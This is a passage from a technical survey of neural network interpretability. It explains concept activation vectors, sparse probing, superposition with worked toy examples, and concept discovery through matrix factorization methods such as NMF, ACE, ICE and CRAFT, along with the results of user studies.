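classifier weights ∝ Σ⁻¹ × (mean with the concept − mean without it)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the neurons vary together among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse shifts weight away from directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The shift can be large. Haufe and colleagues constructed a case in which two classes differ only in the first measurement, yet the best classifier gives the second measurement twice as much weight.

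Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, note that the direction calculated from means and the one found by training a classifier are the same if the within-class variation is equal in all directions. In their tests, calculating CAVs from means was on average 46 times faster than training classifiers and led to similar conclusions.

The choice of direction can still reverse a TCAV result. Suppose an "office worker" score equals the value of neuron 2, which in our example depends only on neckties. The gradient is (0, 1), and adding a beard doesn't change the score. With the classifier's direction, S(x) is negative for every photograph and the TCAV score is 0, as if beards lowered the "office worker" score. With the difference of means from the correlated photographs, S(x) is always positive and the TCAV score is 1.

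Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared classifier weights with the difference of means as concept directions in image networks. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions, and measured how the activations for the same picture changed when the concept was added. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the measured change, but the classifier's weights were better at detecting the concept. They recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept, and the difference of means for measuring or changing its effect.

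That advice doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, where "beard" and "necktie" had similar mean-based directions. They added a penalty that pushes the directions of different concepts to be perpendicular, and the new directions still separated examples almost as well. But the network may not represent its concepts along perpendicular directions. In our example the two directions are 45 degrees apart, so forcing them to be perpendicular would misplace at least one. A layer with d neurons can also have at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

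Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, proposed learning a reading and a writing direction together for each concept, and did so without labels. Their method groups image patches into clusters, with each patch belonging to only a few. The boundary of each cluster supplies a reading direction w. The writing direction s is then estimated from how the activation vector a changes as the reading z = w · a increases:

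s = cov(a, z) / var(z)

They calculate this only from patches that have the concept, assuming that its strength in those patches is unrelated to the strength of other concepts. A penalty also discourages each reading direction from picking up what the network writes for other concepts. The beard classifier avoids this because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. Another part of the method favors concepts that affect the network's predictions.

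In artificial data with eight dimensions, three concepts and two sources of unrelated variation, the method recovered all three pairs. Real networks have no known pairs to compare against, so Doumanoglou and colleagues went back to Network Dissection and its labels to name and score the directions.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions in language models along a continuous range from the difference of means to the best probe. When side effects were equal, the direction that best detected a concept was again not the one that best steered the model toward it. The best steering direction varied with the concept, the layer and the texts.

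### How many neurons does a concept need?

A probe that can use every neuron in a layer reveals little about how widely a concept is spread across them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited their probes to at most k neurons. In their main procedure, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained on those alone and repeated, reducing k from 256 to 1. They tested more than 100 concepts on the MLP neurons of seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

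Some concepts needed only one neuron, usually in the middle layers. Most of these concepts were properties of a whole passage, such as its language. One neuron, for example, was active almost only on French text. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss (a measure of the model's errors in predicting the next token) on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

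The smaller model has about 12,000 MLP neurons and the larger one about 524,000, so the larger model has more room for backup copies. These copies can make ablation understate a neuron's importance.

Other concepts were spread over several polysemantic neurons, especially in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to pairs of words with a special meaning, such as "social security". Three neurons in the same layer responded to this pair, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed. The unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so they rarely produced a high total.

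A good probe that uses several neurons doesn't always mean that the concept is spread across them. A probe for "athlete" might add up separate neurons for different sports. When Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete, most responded to anything about the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron appeared to be about Canada. The same ambiguity affects *Net2Vec*, whose combinations may be built from narrower concepts that the network represents separately.

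### What labels provide and what they cost

With labelled examples, the researcher decides in advance what counts as a concept such as "French text", then uses held-out examples to measure how often the direction misclassifies text. If a reasonably trained linear probe fails, the concept is probably not readable along one direction in that layer. A successful probe supports only a modest conclusion, and Shi and colleagues place it near the bottom of their scale of evidence, well below an experiment that changes the concept and measures the effect on behavior.

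Every concept also needs its own examples, and the negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for "politician", which may find a direction for politics in general if the negative examples are all names of other people, or a direction for people if they are random words. They also found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly when they compared titles with random other text. Across the full data, however, titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the random examples to affect the score.

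Broden contains more than 60,000 annotated images, but many concepts still had too few examples for *Net2Vec*. Like Network Dissection, probes also can't find concepts that nobody has listed. Kim and colleagues suggested that future work could find concepts automatically. They also hoped that people could learn from the concepts behind a network's superhuman performance, but nobody could list all of those concepts in advance.

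## Superposition: more concepts than neurons

A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. A layer with a few thousand neurons can't have a separate neuron for every such person, or even a direction perpendicular to all the others. According to the superposition hypothesis, it can still represent them along overlapping directions.

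### Two definitions

The hypothesis builds on a simpler one, the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it for a given list of m concepts:

a(x) ≈ f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + fₘ(x) wₘ

Here a(x) is the activation vector for input x, f₁(x) is the strength of concept 1 in that input, and w₁ is the direction of concept 1. The hypothesis is only that each concept enters the activation vector as a multiple of a fixed direction. Computing that multiple may still take many nonlinear layers, for example when the concept is whether a photograph shows a dog. The hypothesis can hold for some concepts and fail for others, such as those that need a plane or a curve to represent them.

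To define superposition, we also need a measure of how well a readout recovers a concept's strength:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the readout) / (variance of the concept's strength)

A perfect readout has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. For Prieto and colleagues, a set of concepts is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Overlap: each concept's direction has a nonzero dot product with at least one other direction in the set.
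2. Recoverability: a single readout recovers every concept in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

"Beard" and "necktie" in the earlier example meet both conditions, because their directions overlap but a readout can still recover both exactly. However, storing two concepts in two neurons saves no space. Overlap is unavoidable only when m is greater than d, because the directions cannot then all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only for that case.

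### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron and superposition is a property of a set of directions, so a network can have the first without the second. The rotation that Shi and colleagues use to produce polysemantic neurons is an example. If we turn the "dog" and "outdoors" directions 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, they lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are then polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the two directions are still perpendicular.

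But the dot product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still perpendicular and the two concepts are not in superposition. For example, a photograph of a dog indoors has the activation vector (0.71, 0.71), which gives a reading of 1 for "dog" and 0 for "outdoors".

A rotation changes neuron values but not the dot product of two directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call polysemanticity a local property, which a researcher can demonstrate by studying one neuron. Superposition is a global property, and showing it conclusively requires finding more concepts than neurons.

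Conversely, if a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several of them. This can happen even when no concept is spread across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one property of Python code and one property of romance novels. Text is rarely both, so the network could use the context to tell which property was present.

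### Two concepts in one neuron

Suppose a layer must store two concepts in one neuron. Each concept is independently present (fᵢ = 1) with probability p and absent (fᵢ = 0) otherwise. Shi and colleagues work through the case where concept 1 adds 1 to the neuron's value a and concept 2 subtracts 1, so a = f₁ − f₂. The readout is ReLU(a) for concept 1 and ReLU(−a) for concept 2.

| Concepts present | Probability | Neuron's value | Readout |
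|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Concept 1 only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Concept 2 only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

The readout is wrong only when both concepts are present, and then it is off by 1 for each, so the expected total squared error is 2p². If the neuron stored only concept 1 and the readout always gave 0 for concept 2, the error would be p. Sharing the neuron gives a smaller error whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

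For each concept, R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the concepts become rarer.

A linear readout does much worse. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and a. Their covariance is p(1 − p), and their variances are p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p), so

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

for every value of p. To do better, a straight line would have to give 1 when a = 1 but 0 both when a = 0 and when a = −1, which no straight line can do. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a concept that the layer stores almost perfectly.

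The neuron in this example has to take negative values. A coordinate of the residual stream can be negative, but an MLP neuron's activation after a ReLU can't.

### Three concepts in two neurons

With two neurons, three directions can point 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Each color's reading is its own strength minus half the sum of the other two colors' strengths, and a ReLU replaces negative readings with zero.

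| Strengths of red, green, blue | Activation vector | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single active concept exactly, but it recovers two equally strong concepts at half strength. Three equally strong concepts cancel out and leave the same activation vector as an input with no color, so no readout could recover them.

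### How much overlap is unavoidable

For m directions of length 1 in a layer with d neurons, where m is greater than d, the squared dot products have a minimum total:

sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ m(m − d)/d

The dot products of m unit-length directions in a d-dimensional space form an m-by-m matrix. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to m, which is also the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero because the directions lie in a d-dimensional space. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues all equal m/d, giving d × (m/d)² = m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves m²/d − m, or m(m − d)/d, as the smallest possible sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

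For the three colors in a plane, the minimum total overlap is 3 × (3 − 2)/2 = 1.5. The six ordered pairs each have a squared dot product of 1/4, which adds up to 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, so this arrangement reaches the minimum.

In a larger layer, this overlap can be spread across many pairs of directions, so that each pair overlaps only slightly. With 10,000 directions and 1,000 neurons, the squared dot products total at least 90,000, but there are almost 100 million ordered pairs. The average squared dot product can therefore be as low as 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical dot product of 0.03.

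Small overlaps can still add up. If no dot product exceeds 0.03 and no strength exceeds 1, five active concepts can add at most 0.15 to the reading of an absent concept. A hundred active concepts could add as much as 3, which is more than an active concept's own strength could contribute to its reading.

### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from fewer measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here, the activation vector supplies d equations for m unknown strengths. With more unknowns than equations, infinitely many answers can fit. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example from the color layer, where a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the vector (1/3, 0).

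If we know that at most two of the three colors are present, we can rule out salmon, which leaves only dark red. Sparsity helps in the same way in larger layers, because very few of the possible answers use only a handful of concepts.

The number of neurons required depends on the readout. Suppose at most k of the m concepts are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a readout that searches for a sparse answer needs on the order of k log(m/k) neurons, provided the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. A single linear map that must work for every combination of k concepts needs nearly k² neurons, up to logarithmic factors.

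Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a readout made of a linear map followed by a ReLU, for concepts that are either on or off. When the concepts' directions are spread as evenly as possible, this readout can identify every set of up to about √d active concepts. It almost always identifies randomly chosen sets up to a size on the order of d/log m.

The number of concepts active at once, k, usually grows with the total number of concepts, m. If each concept is present in 1% of inputs, for example, doubling m also doubles k. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the limit on m is then proportional to the number of neurons, not exponential in it as the logarithms alone might suggest. The limit rises steeply as concepts become rarer.

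These results also assume that the readout knows the concept directions. A researcher studying a trained network has to find them first.

### What small trained networks do

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition by building small networks in which they knew every concept. The input x was a list of m concept strengths. Each strength was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

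h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the concept directions, and the same directions are used for the readout. A negative bias b helps remove small unwanted readings. Training minimized the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each concept. The researchers varied the sparsity and importance of the concepts, the size of the network, and whether concepts tended to occur together.

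With 20 concepts and 5 hidden dimensions, the network stored only the five most important concepts, along perpendicular directions, if all the concepts were always present. A version without the ReLU did the same however rare the concepts were. With the ReLU, the network stored more concepts as they became rarer, at first in opposite pairs like the +1 and −1 above. The less important concepts began to share dimensions first.

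When the network had two concepts and one hidden dimension, gradually changing the sparsity or relative importance of the concepts made the solution jump between ignoring a concept, giving it the whole dimension, and storing both concepts in opposite directions.

The researchers then trained networks with 400 equally important concepts and 30 hidden dimensions. For each concept, they calculated the share of a dimension it received:

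share of concept i = |wᵢ|² / sum over all j of (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here |wᵢ| is the length of wᵢ, which training can change, and ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. For the three colors, the share is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The shares clustered around a few fractions that match regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Concepts | Dimensions | Share per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
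| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Separate shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so each concept interfered only with others in the same shape. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, replicated several of the basic results. The Redwood team found that the transitions looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model.

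Concepts in real data also tend to occur together, which affects how a network arranges their directions. In the toy networks, concepts that often occurred together had perpendicular directions if there was room and similar directions if there wasn't. Elhage and colleagues found that these concepts could merge into one when there was very little room. Concepts that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions.

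Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks on real text. Their concepts were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as prepositions, and the network had to record which of them appeared in each passage. When they compressed the list heavily or penalized large weights, words with related meanings clustered together and the months formed a circle. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helped the network because the two words often appear in the same passage, so the presence of one is evidence for the other. Two directions can therefore overlap because their concepts are related, as well as because the network lacks space.

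### Older versions of the idea

The word "superposition" is older than these experiments. Klindt and colleagues quote a definition by Paul Smolensky from 1990, in which a representation Ψ is superpositional if

Ψ(A and B) = Ψ(A) + Ψ(B)

They tested this property with an elephant and a pink ball. Smolensky's definition requires only that representations add up. A layer with one neuron per concept could satisfy it, so the definition is closer to what researchers now call the linear representation hypothesis.

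Word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, provide an early example of more directions than dimensions. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) argues that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its separate senses would have. It proves this for a simplified model of how text is produced, in which each sense's weight is its share of the word's uses.

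They tested the prediction by inventing ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one new word throughout the text, and trained a vector for each new word. With 10 pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted one was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

Arora and colleagues then looked for word senses without labels. They learned about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space and rebuilt each word's vector from at most five of them. The words nearest to the directions for "tie" included "trousers", "scoreline" and "wires", but one direction was about opera singers, which they counted as a mistake. The method did about as well as non-native English speakers at picking a word's true senses from a list of 20.

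This is good evidence that trained vectors can hold more recoverable directions than they have dimensions. But a word embedding mixes all the senses of "tie" regardless of the sentence, whereas an activation vector inside a transformer depends on the context.

### Evidence from language models

The strongest early evidence of superposition in transformers comes from polysemantic neurons that together detected the term "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons for all 21 compound terms they tested.

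Word pairs are well suited to superposition because only one pair can end at a given token. "Social security" and "prime factors" can share a neuron without ever being active at once, so the network only has to distinguish between them, rather than separate their contributions to a combined value.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In an idealized model of how neurons could detect many word pairs, the neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. The early layers of all seven language models showed this pattern much more clearly than later layers. But the researchers studied only 21 compound terms, and a layer has thousands of neurons, so they didn't meet their own standard for conclusive evidence, which is to identify more concepts than neurons.

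Polysemantic neurons could also result from the rotation described above, or from chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on small networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own. Even in these networks, the random starting weights can lead several concepts to end up on the same neuron, and some training methods then keep them there.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) suggests that a neuron in a language model may look polysemantic simply because it responds to a word with several meanings. A neuron that responds to both "financial bank" and "river bank", for example, may be responding to the word "bank" before the network has distinguished the two meanings. The paper attributes most of the overlap found by standard measures to shared word forms and only a small remainder to superposition.

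A researcher may also miss what a neuron's inputs have in common. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery. They acknowledge that what counts as a shared meaning is subjective. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model each of these explanations accounts for.

### The residual stream and MLP neurons

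Polysemanticity in the residual stream is weak evidence of superposition. The stream's axes are mostly arbitrary, so we would expect its coordinates to be polysemantic even if every concept had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

The better argument for superposition in the residual stream is based on counting. Suppose a transformer has 12 blocks, a residual stream with 768 dimensions, and MLPs four times as wide as the stream. It then has 12 × 4 × 768 = 36,864 MLP neurons, each of which writes to the stream along its own direction. At most 768 of these directions can be perpendicular to one another, so even if every neuron represented exactly one concept, and each a different one, some concepts would have to overlap in the stream. This does not show that later layers can recover each concept.

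MLP neurons have a privileged basis, and it is harder for concepts to share them because the nonlinear function acts on the mixture. Elhage and colleagues studied this with a network that had to output the absolute value of each concept's strength, which could now be negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the simplest solution uses two neurons per concept, so 40 neurons would be enough for 20 concepts. They trained networks with 40 neurons on 100 concepts. When the concepts were common, each neuron handled only one. When the concepts were rare enough, they shared neurons, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more of them. At intermediate levels of sparsity, some neurons handled a single concept and others were polysemantic.

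Computing new concepts takes more neurons than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of m results of the form "A and B". If only a few results are true at once, storing them takes on the order of log m dimensions. Computing them takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, if the network has a fixed number of layers and stores its weights at a fixed precision. For a million results, log₂ m is about 20 and √(m log₂ m) is about 4,500. Results can still share neurons, but far less than they can share storage dimensions.

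Evidence of superposition in the residual stream therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons are in superposition too. In 2026, some researchers argued that MLP neurons mostly represent single concepts. Even if they are right, the residual stream could still hold many more concepts than it has dimensions.

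## Concept discovery as matrix factorisation

A probe finds one direction at a time, and only for a concept that somebody has labelled. Factorization looks for many directions at once, by searching for codes Z and a dictionary D whose product is as close as possible to the stacked activation vectors A:

minimize ‖A − ZD‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries, so this is the total squared error over every input and neuron. As with photograph P, the neuron axes and any rotation of them give zero error. Every method therefore adds constraints on Z or D, which determine the directions it finds.

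In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the label-free methods then used for image networks all solve this problem under different constraints. The table lists the main choices and a semi-non-negative version that researchers later applied to language models.

| Method | Constraint on the codes Z | Constraint on the dictionary D |
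|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Exactly one atom per input, in the amount 1 | None |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | Atoms perpendicular, so at most d of them |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | No negative entries | No negative entries |
| Semi-non-negative factorization | No negative entries | None |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Only a few atoms per input | Atoms of length 1, possibly more than d |

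Each constraint is an assumption about how the network stores concepts. k-means assumes that each input has a single concept, PCA that concepts lie at right angles, and NMF that concepts can only add to a neuron's value. Sparse dictionary learning allows any angles and any number of concepts, provided that few are present in any one input.

### Three colors, three answers

The layer that stores red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart in two neurons shows how much the constraint matters. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose we have six inputs that each show a single color, with each color appearing once at strength 1 and once at strength 2. Their activation vectors are the three directions and their doubles. We give these vectors to three methods without color labels, then test the dictionary each method learns on a new input that is both red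 and green, with activation vector (0.5, 0.87).

| Method | Atoms | Total squared error on the six inputs | Code for red and green together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 2 atoms | Any perpendicular pair | 0 | Depends on the pair |
| k-means, 3 atoms | (1.5, 0), (−0.75, 1.30), (−0.75, −1.30) | 1.5 | Red or green, a tie |
| Sparse non-negative code, 3 atoms | The three color directions | 0 | 1 red, 1 green |

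PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most. These six vectors vary equally in every direction, so every perpendicular pair of atoms is an equally good solution. Any such pair can match at most one of the three colors. If red inputs were more common, the first atom would line up with red. The second would be perpendicular to it, so green would have a positive amount of that second atom and blue a negative amount.

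The k-means centers point along the color directions, but each is the average of a weak and a strong input, so k-means reconstructs both inputs with strength 1.5. The mixed input is equally far from the red and green centers, and k-means can assign it to only one of them. If mixtures were common, k-means would need a separate cluster for each combination of colors.

Ordinary NMF cannot represent these data because some entries are negative. If the codes must be non-negative but the atoms can have negative entries, and each input may use only one atom, the three color directions are the only three atoms that rebuild all six inputs exactly. The mixed input can then be rebuilt from two of them.

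The factorisation finds the colors mainly because of the limit on how many atoms each input can use. If every input could use two atoms and we looked only at the error, the atoms (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5) would do just as well, though none of them is a color. For example, the weak red input can be rebuilt as 0.58 of the first plus 1.15 of the second.

### Sparse coding and how to solve it

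Sparse dictionary learning began in neuroscience. Cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. PCA on small patches of natural photographs doesn't produce a full set of such patterns, as Olshausen and Field (1996) showed. In Olshausen and Field (1996), *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, the same two researchers tried to account for the cells by looking for atoms that could rebuild each patch with little activity. A common way to write this goal is:

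minimize ‖A − ZD‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all codes)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for using atoms. In the color example, both dictionaries reconstruct the weak red input perfectly, but the penalty favors the color directions because it is 1 with them and 0.58 + 1.15 = 1.73 with the other three atoms.

The atoms that Olshausen and Field learned from photographs, without any labelled edges, resembled the patterns that these brain cells respond to. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they considered dictionaries with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions, and noted that such atoms have to overlap.

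Finding Z and D together is hard, but finding either one is much easier when the other is fixed. Most procedures therefore alternate. K-SVD, a standard procedure from signal processing, repeats two steps:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed. For each input, choose at most K atoms and the amounts that rebuild it best, usually by adding one atom at a time.
2. Update the atoms one by one. For each atom, take the inputs that use it and subtract what the other atoms contribute to them. Then replace the atom with the single direction that best fits what is left, and adjust its amounts to match.

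Suppose K is 1, and the dictionary has the correct green and blue atoms but (0.8, 0.6) in place of red. Step 1 assigns both red inputs to this atom, in the amounts 0.8 and 1.6, with a total squared error of 1.8. Step 2 replaces the atom with (1, 0), the direction that best fits the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0). The amounts become 1 and 2, and the error drops to zero. A real run starts with every atom wrong and can get stuck in a solution that no single step improves. Two runs from different starting points can therefore end with different dictionaries.

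### ACE: clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, wanted to keep TCAV's test of whether a class depends on a concept, but without collecting examples of each concept by hand. For a class such as "police van", their method, ACE, works as follows:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The small segments tend to show textures, and the large ones parts or whole objects.
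2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, pad it with gray, and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Sort the resulting 7,250 activation vectors into 25 clusters with k-means.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each cluster's center. Discard clusters that are very small or come from only a few images.
5. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the positive examples.

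Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception-V3, an image network trained on ImageNet. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked through. A researcher who had to list concepts in advance might well have left jerseys out.

Thirty people then took part in two tests. In the first, they saw six images and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts from Broden, the hand-labelled collection. In the second, they saw four segments from an ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and had to choose the more meaningful set. They chose the ACE set 95.6% of the time. When asked to describe it in one word, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym.

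Step 4 makes the first test easier because it removes the segments that fit their cluster least well. The tests show that ACE's clusters look coherent to people, but people only partly agree on what to call them.

To test whether the network relied on these concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from images. Without the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The researchers also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly.

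Some clusters were harder to interpret. ACE found three concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the network distinguishes between them or the clustering had split one concept into three. k-means also assigns each segment to a single cluster, so a segment showing both a wheel and asphalt counts as only one of them.

### ICE: which factorization do people understand?

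*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which drops the segments and factorizes the activation vectors at every position of a late convolutional layer. Chris Olah and colleagues had already done this with NMF in 2018, before ACE. Zhang and colleagues added a comparison of k-means, PCA and NMF on the same layers.

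ICE is "invertible" because multiplying the codes by the dictionary gives back approximate activation vectors, which the rest of the network can process. The change in the network's output measures how much information the factorization lost. PCA did best on this measure, NMF came close, and k-means was clearly worst.

The methods ranked differently when tested with people. Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 participants and divided them into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three networks. After five practice images, each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted, and the participant had to pick the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each illustrated with five examples. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

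| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA by a wide margin in all three cases. Its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3, which is unsurprising with fewer than 20 people per group. Zhang and colleagues concluded that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from clustering.

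PCA reconstructed the activations best, but people understood its atoms least, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary contains concepts. The participants' confidence was no better a guide. In the first row of the table, those who saw PCA's concepts reported 78.3% confidence in their answers, compared with 77.7% for those who saw NMF's, although they were right only half as often.

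### CRAFT: crops, importance and heatmaps

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) combines NMF with image pieces like those in ACE. It replaces the gray-padded segments with rectangular crops, since many networks see crops during training and the padding can distort the activations. It also chooses images differently, studying the class "shovel" with every image that the network classifies as a shovel, whether or not the image shows one.

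The researcher then averages each crop's activations over all positions, stacks the averages into a matrix A, and factorizes A with NMF. To see what an atom represents, the researcher looks at the crops with the largest amounts of it.

CRAFT then estimates how much each concept matters to the output. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how the class score varies. The importance of concept i is a total Sobol index:

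importance of concept i = (average variance of the score when only Mᵢ varies) / (variance of the score when every M varies)

Suppose the score is 4M₁ + 2M₂. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the two concepts contribute variances of 16/12 and 4/12, out of a total of 20/12. Their importances are 0.8 and 0.2. If concepts interact, each interaction counts toward the importance of every concept involved.

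CRAFT traces how much of each concept an image contains back through the factorization to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for each concept. In one example, a network mistook a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel. The two concepts that most influenced this prediction were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when shoveling snow.

Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. Each score below is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

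| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Types of leaf | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT's explanations helped people a great deal in predicting the biased classifier's outputs, but on the leaf images they were barely more helpful than the best heatmap. On the fox images, people did worse with CRAFT's explanations than with none. A concept can be easy to recognize without helping people predict what the network will do.

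When a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT splits it into narrower concepts by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorizing their activations in an earlier layer. In one test, 36 machine learning experts and 37 non-experts had to find the odd one out among five crops. With the narrower concepts, accuracy rose from 70% to 75% for experts and from 61% to 67% for non-experts, but only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the broad concept or the narrower one, both groups chose the narrower one about three times in four.

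### What each constraint costs

In their 2023 paper on the common objective, Fel and colleagues compared the three factorizations on the layer just before the output in three image networks. The figures for ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, are typical:

| Method | Relative error | Share of codes equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
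| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

Instability was measured by repeating each factorization on different subsets of the images, pairing up the atoms from different runs, and checking how far the pairs differed. PCA reconstructs the activations most accurately, but its atoms vary most with the choice of images.

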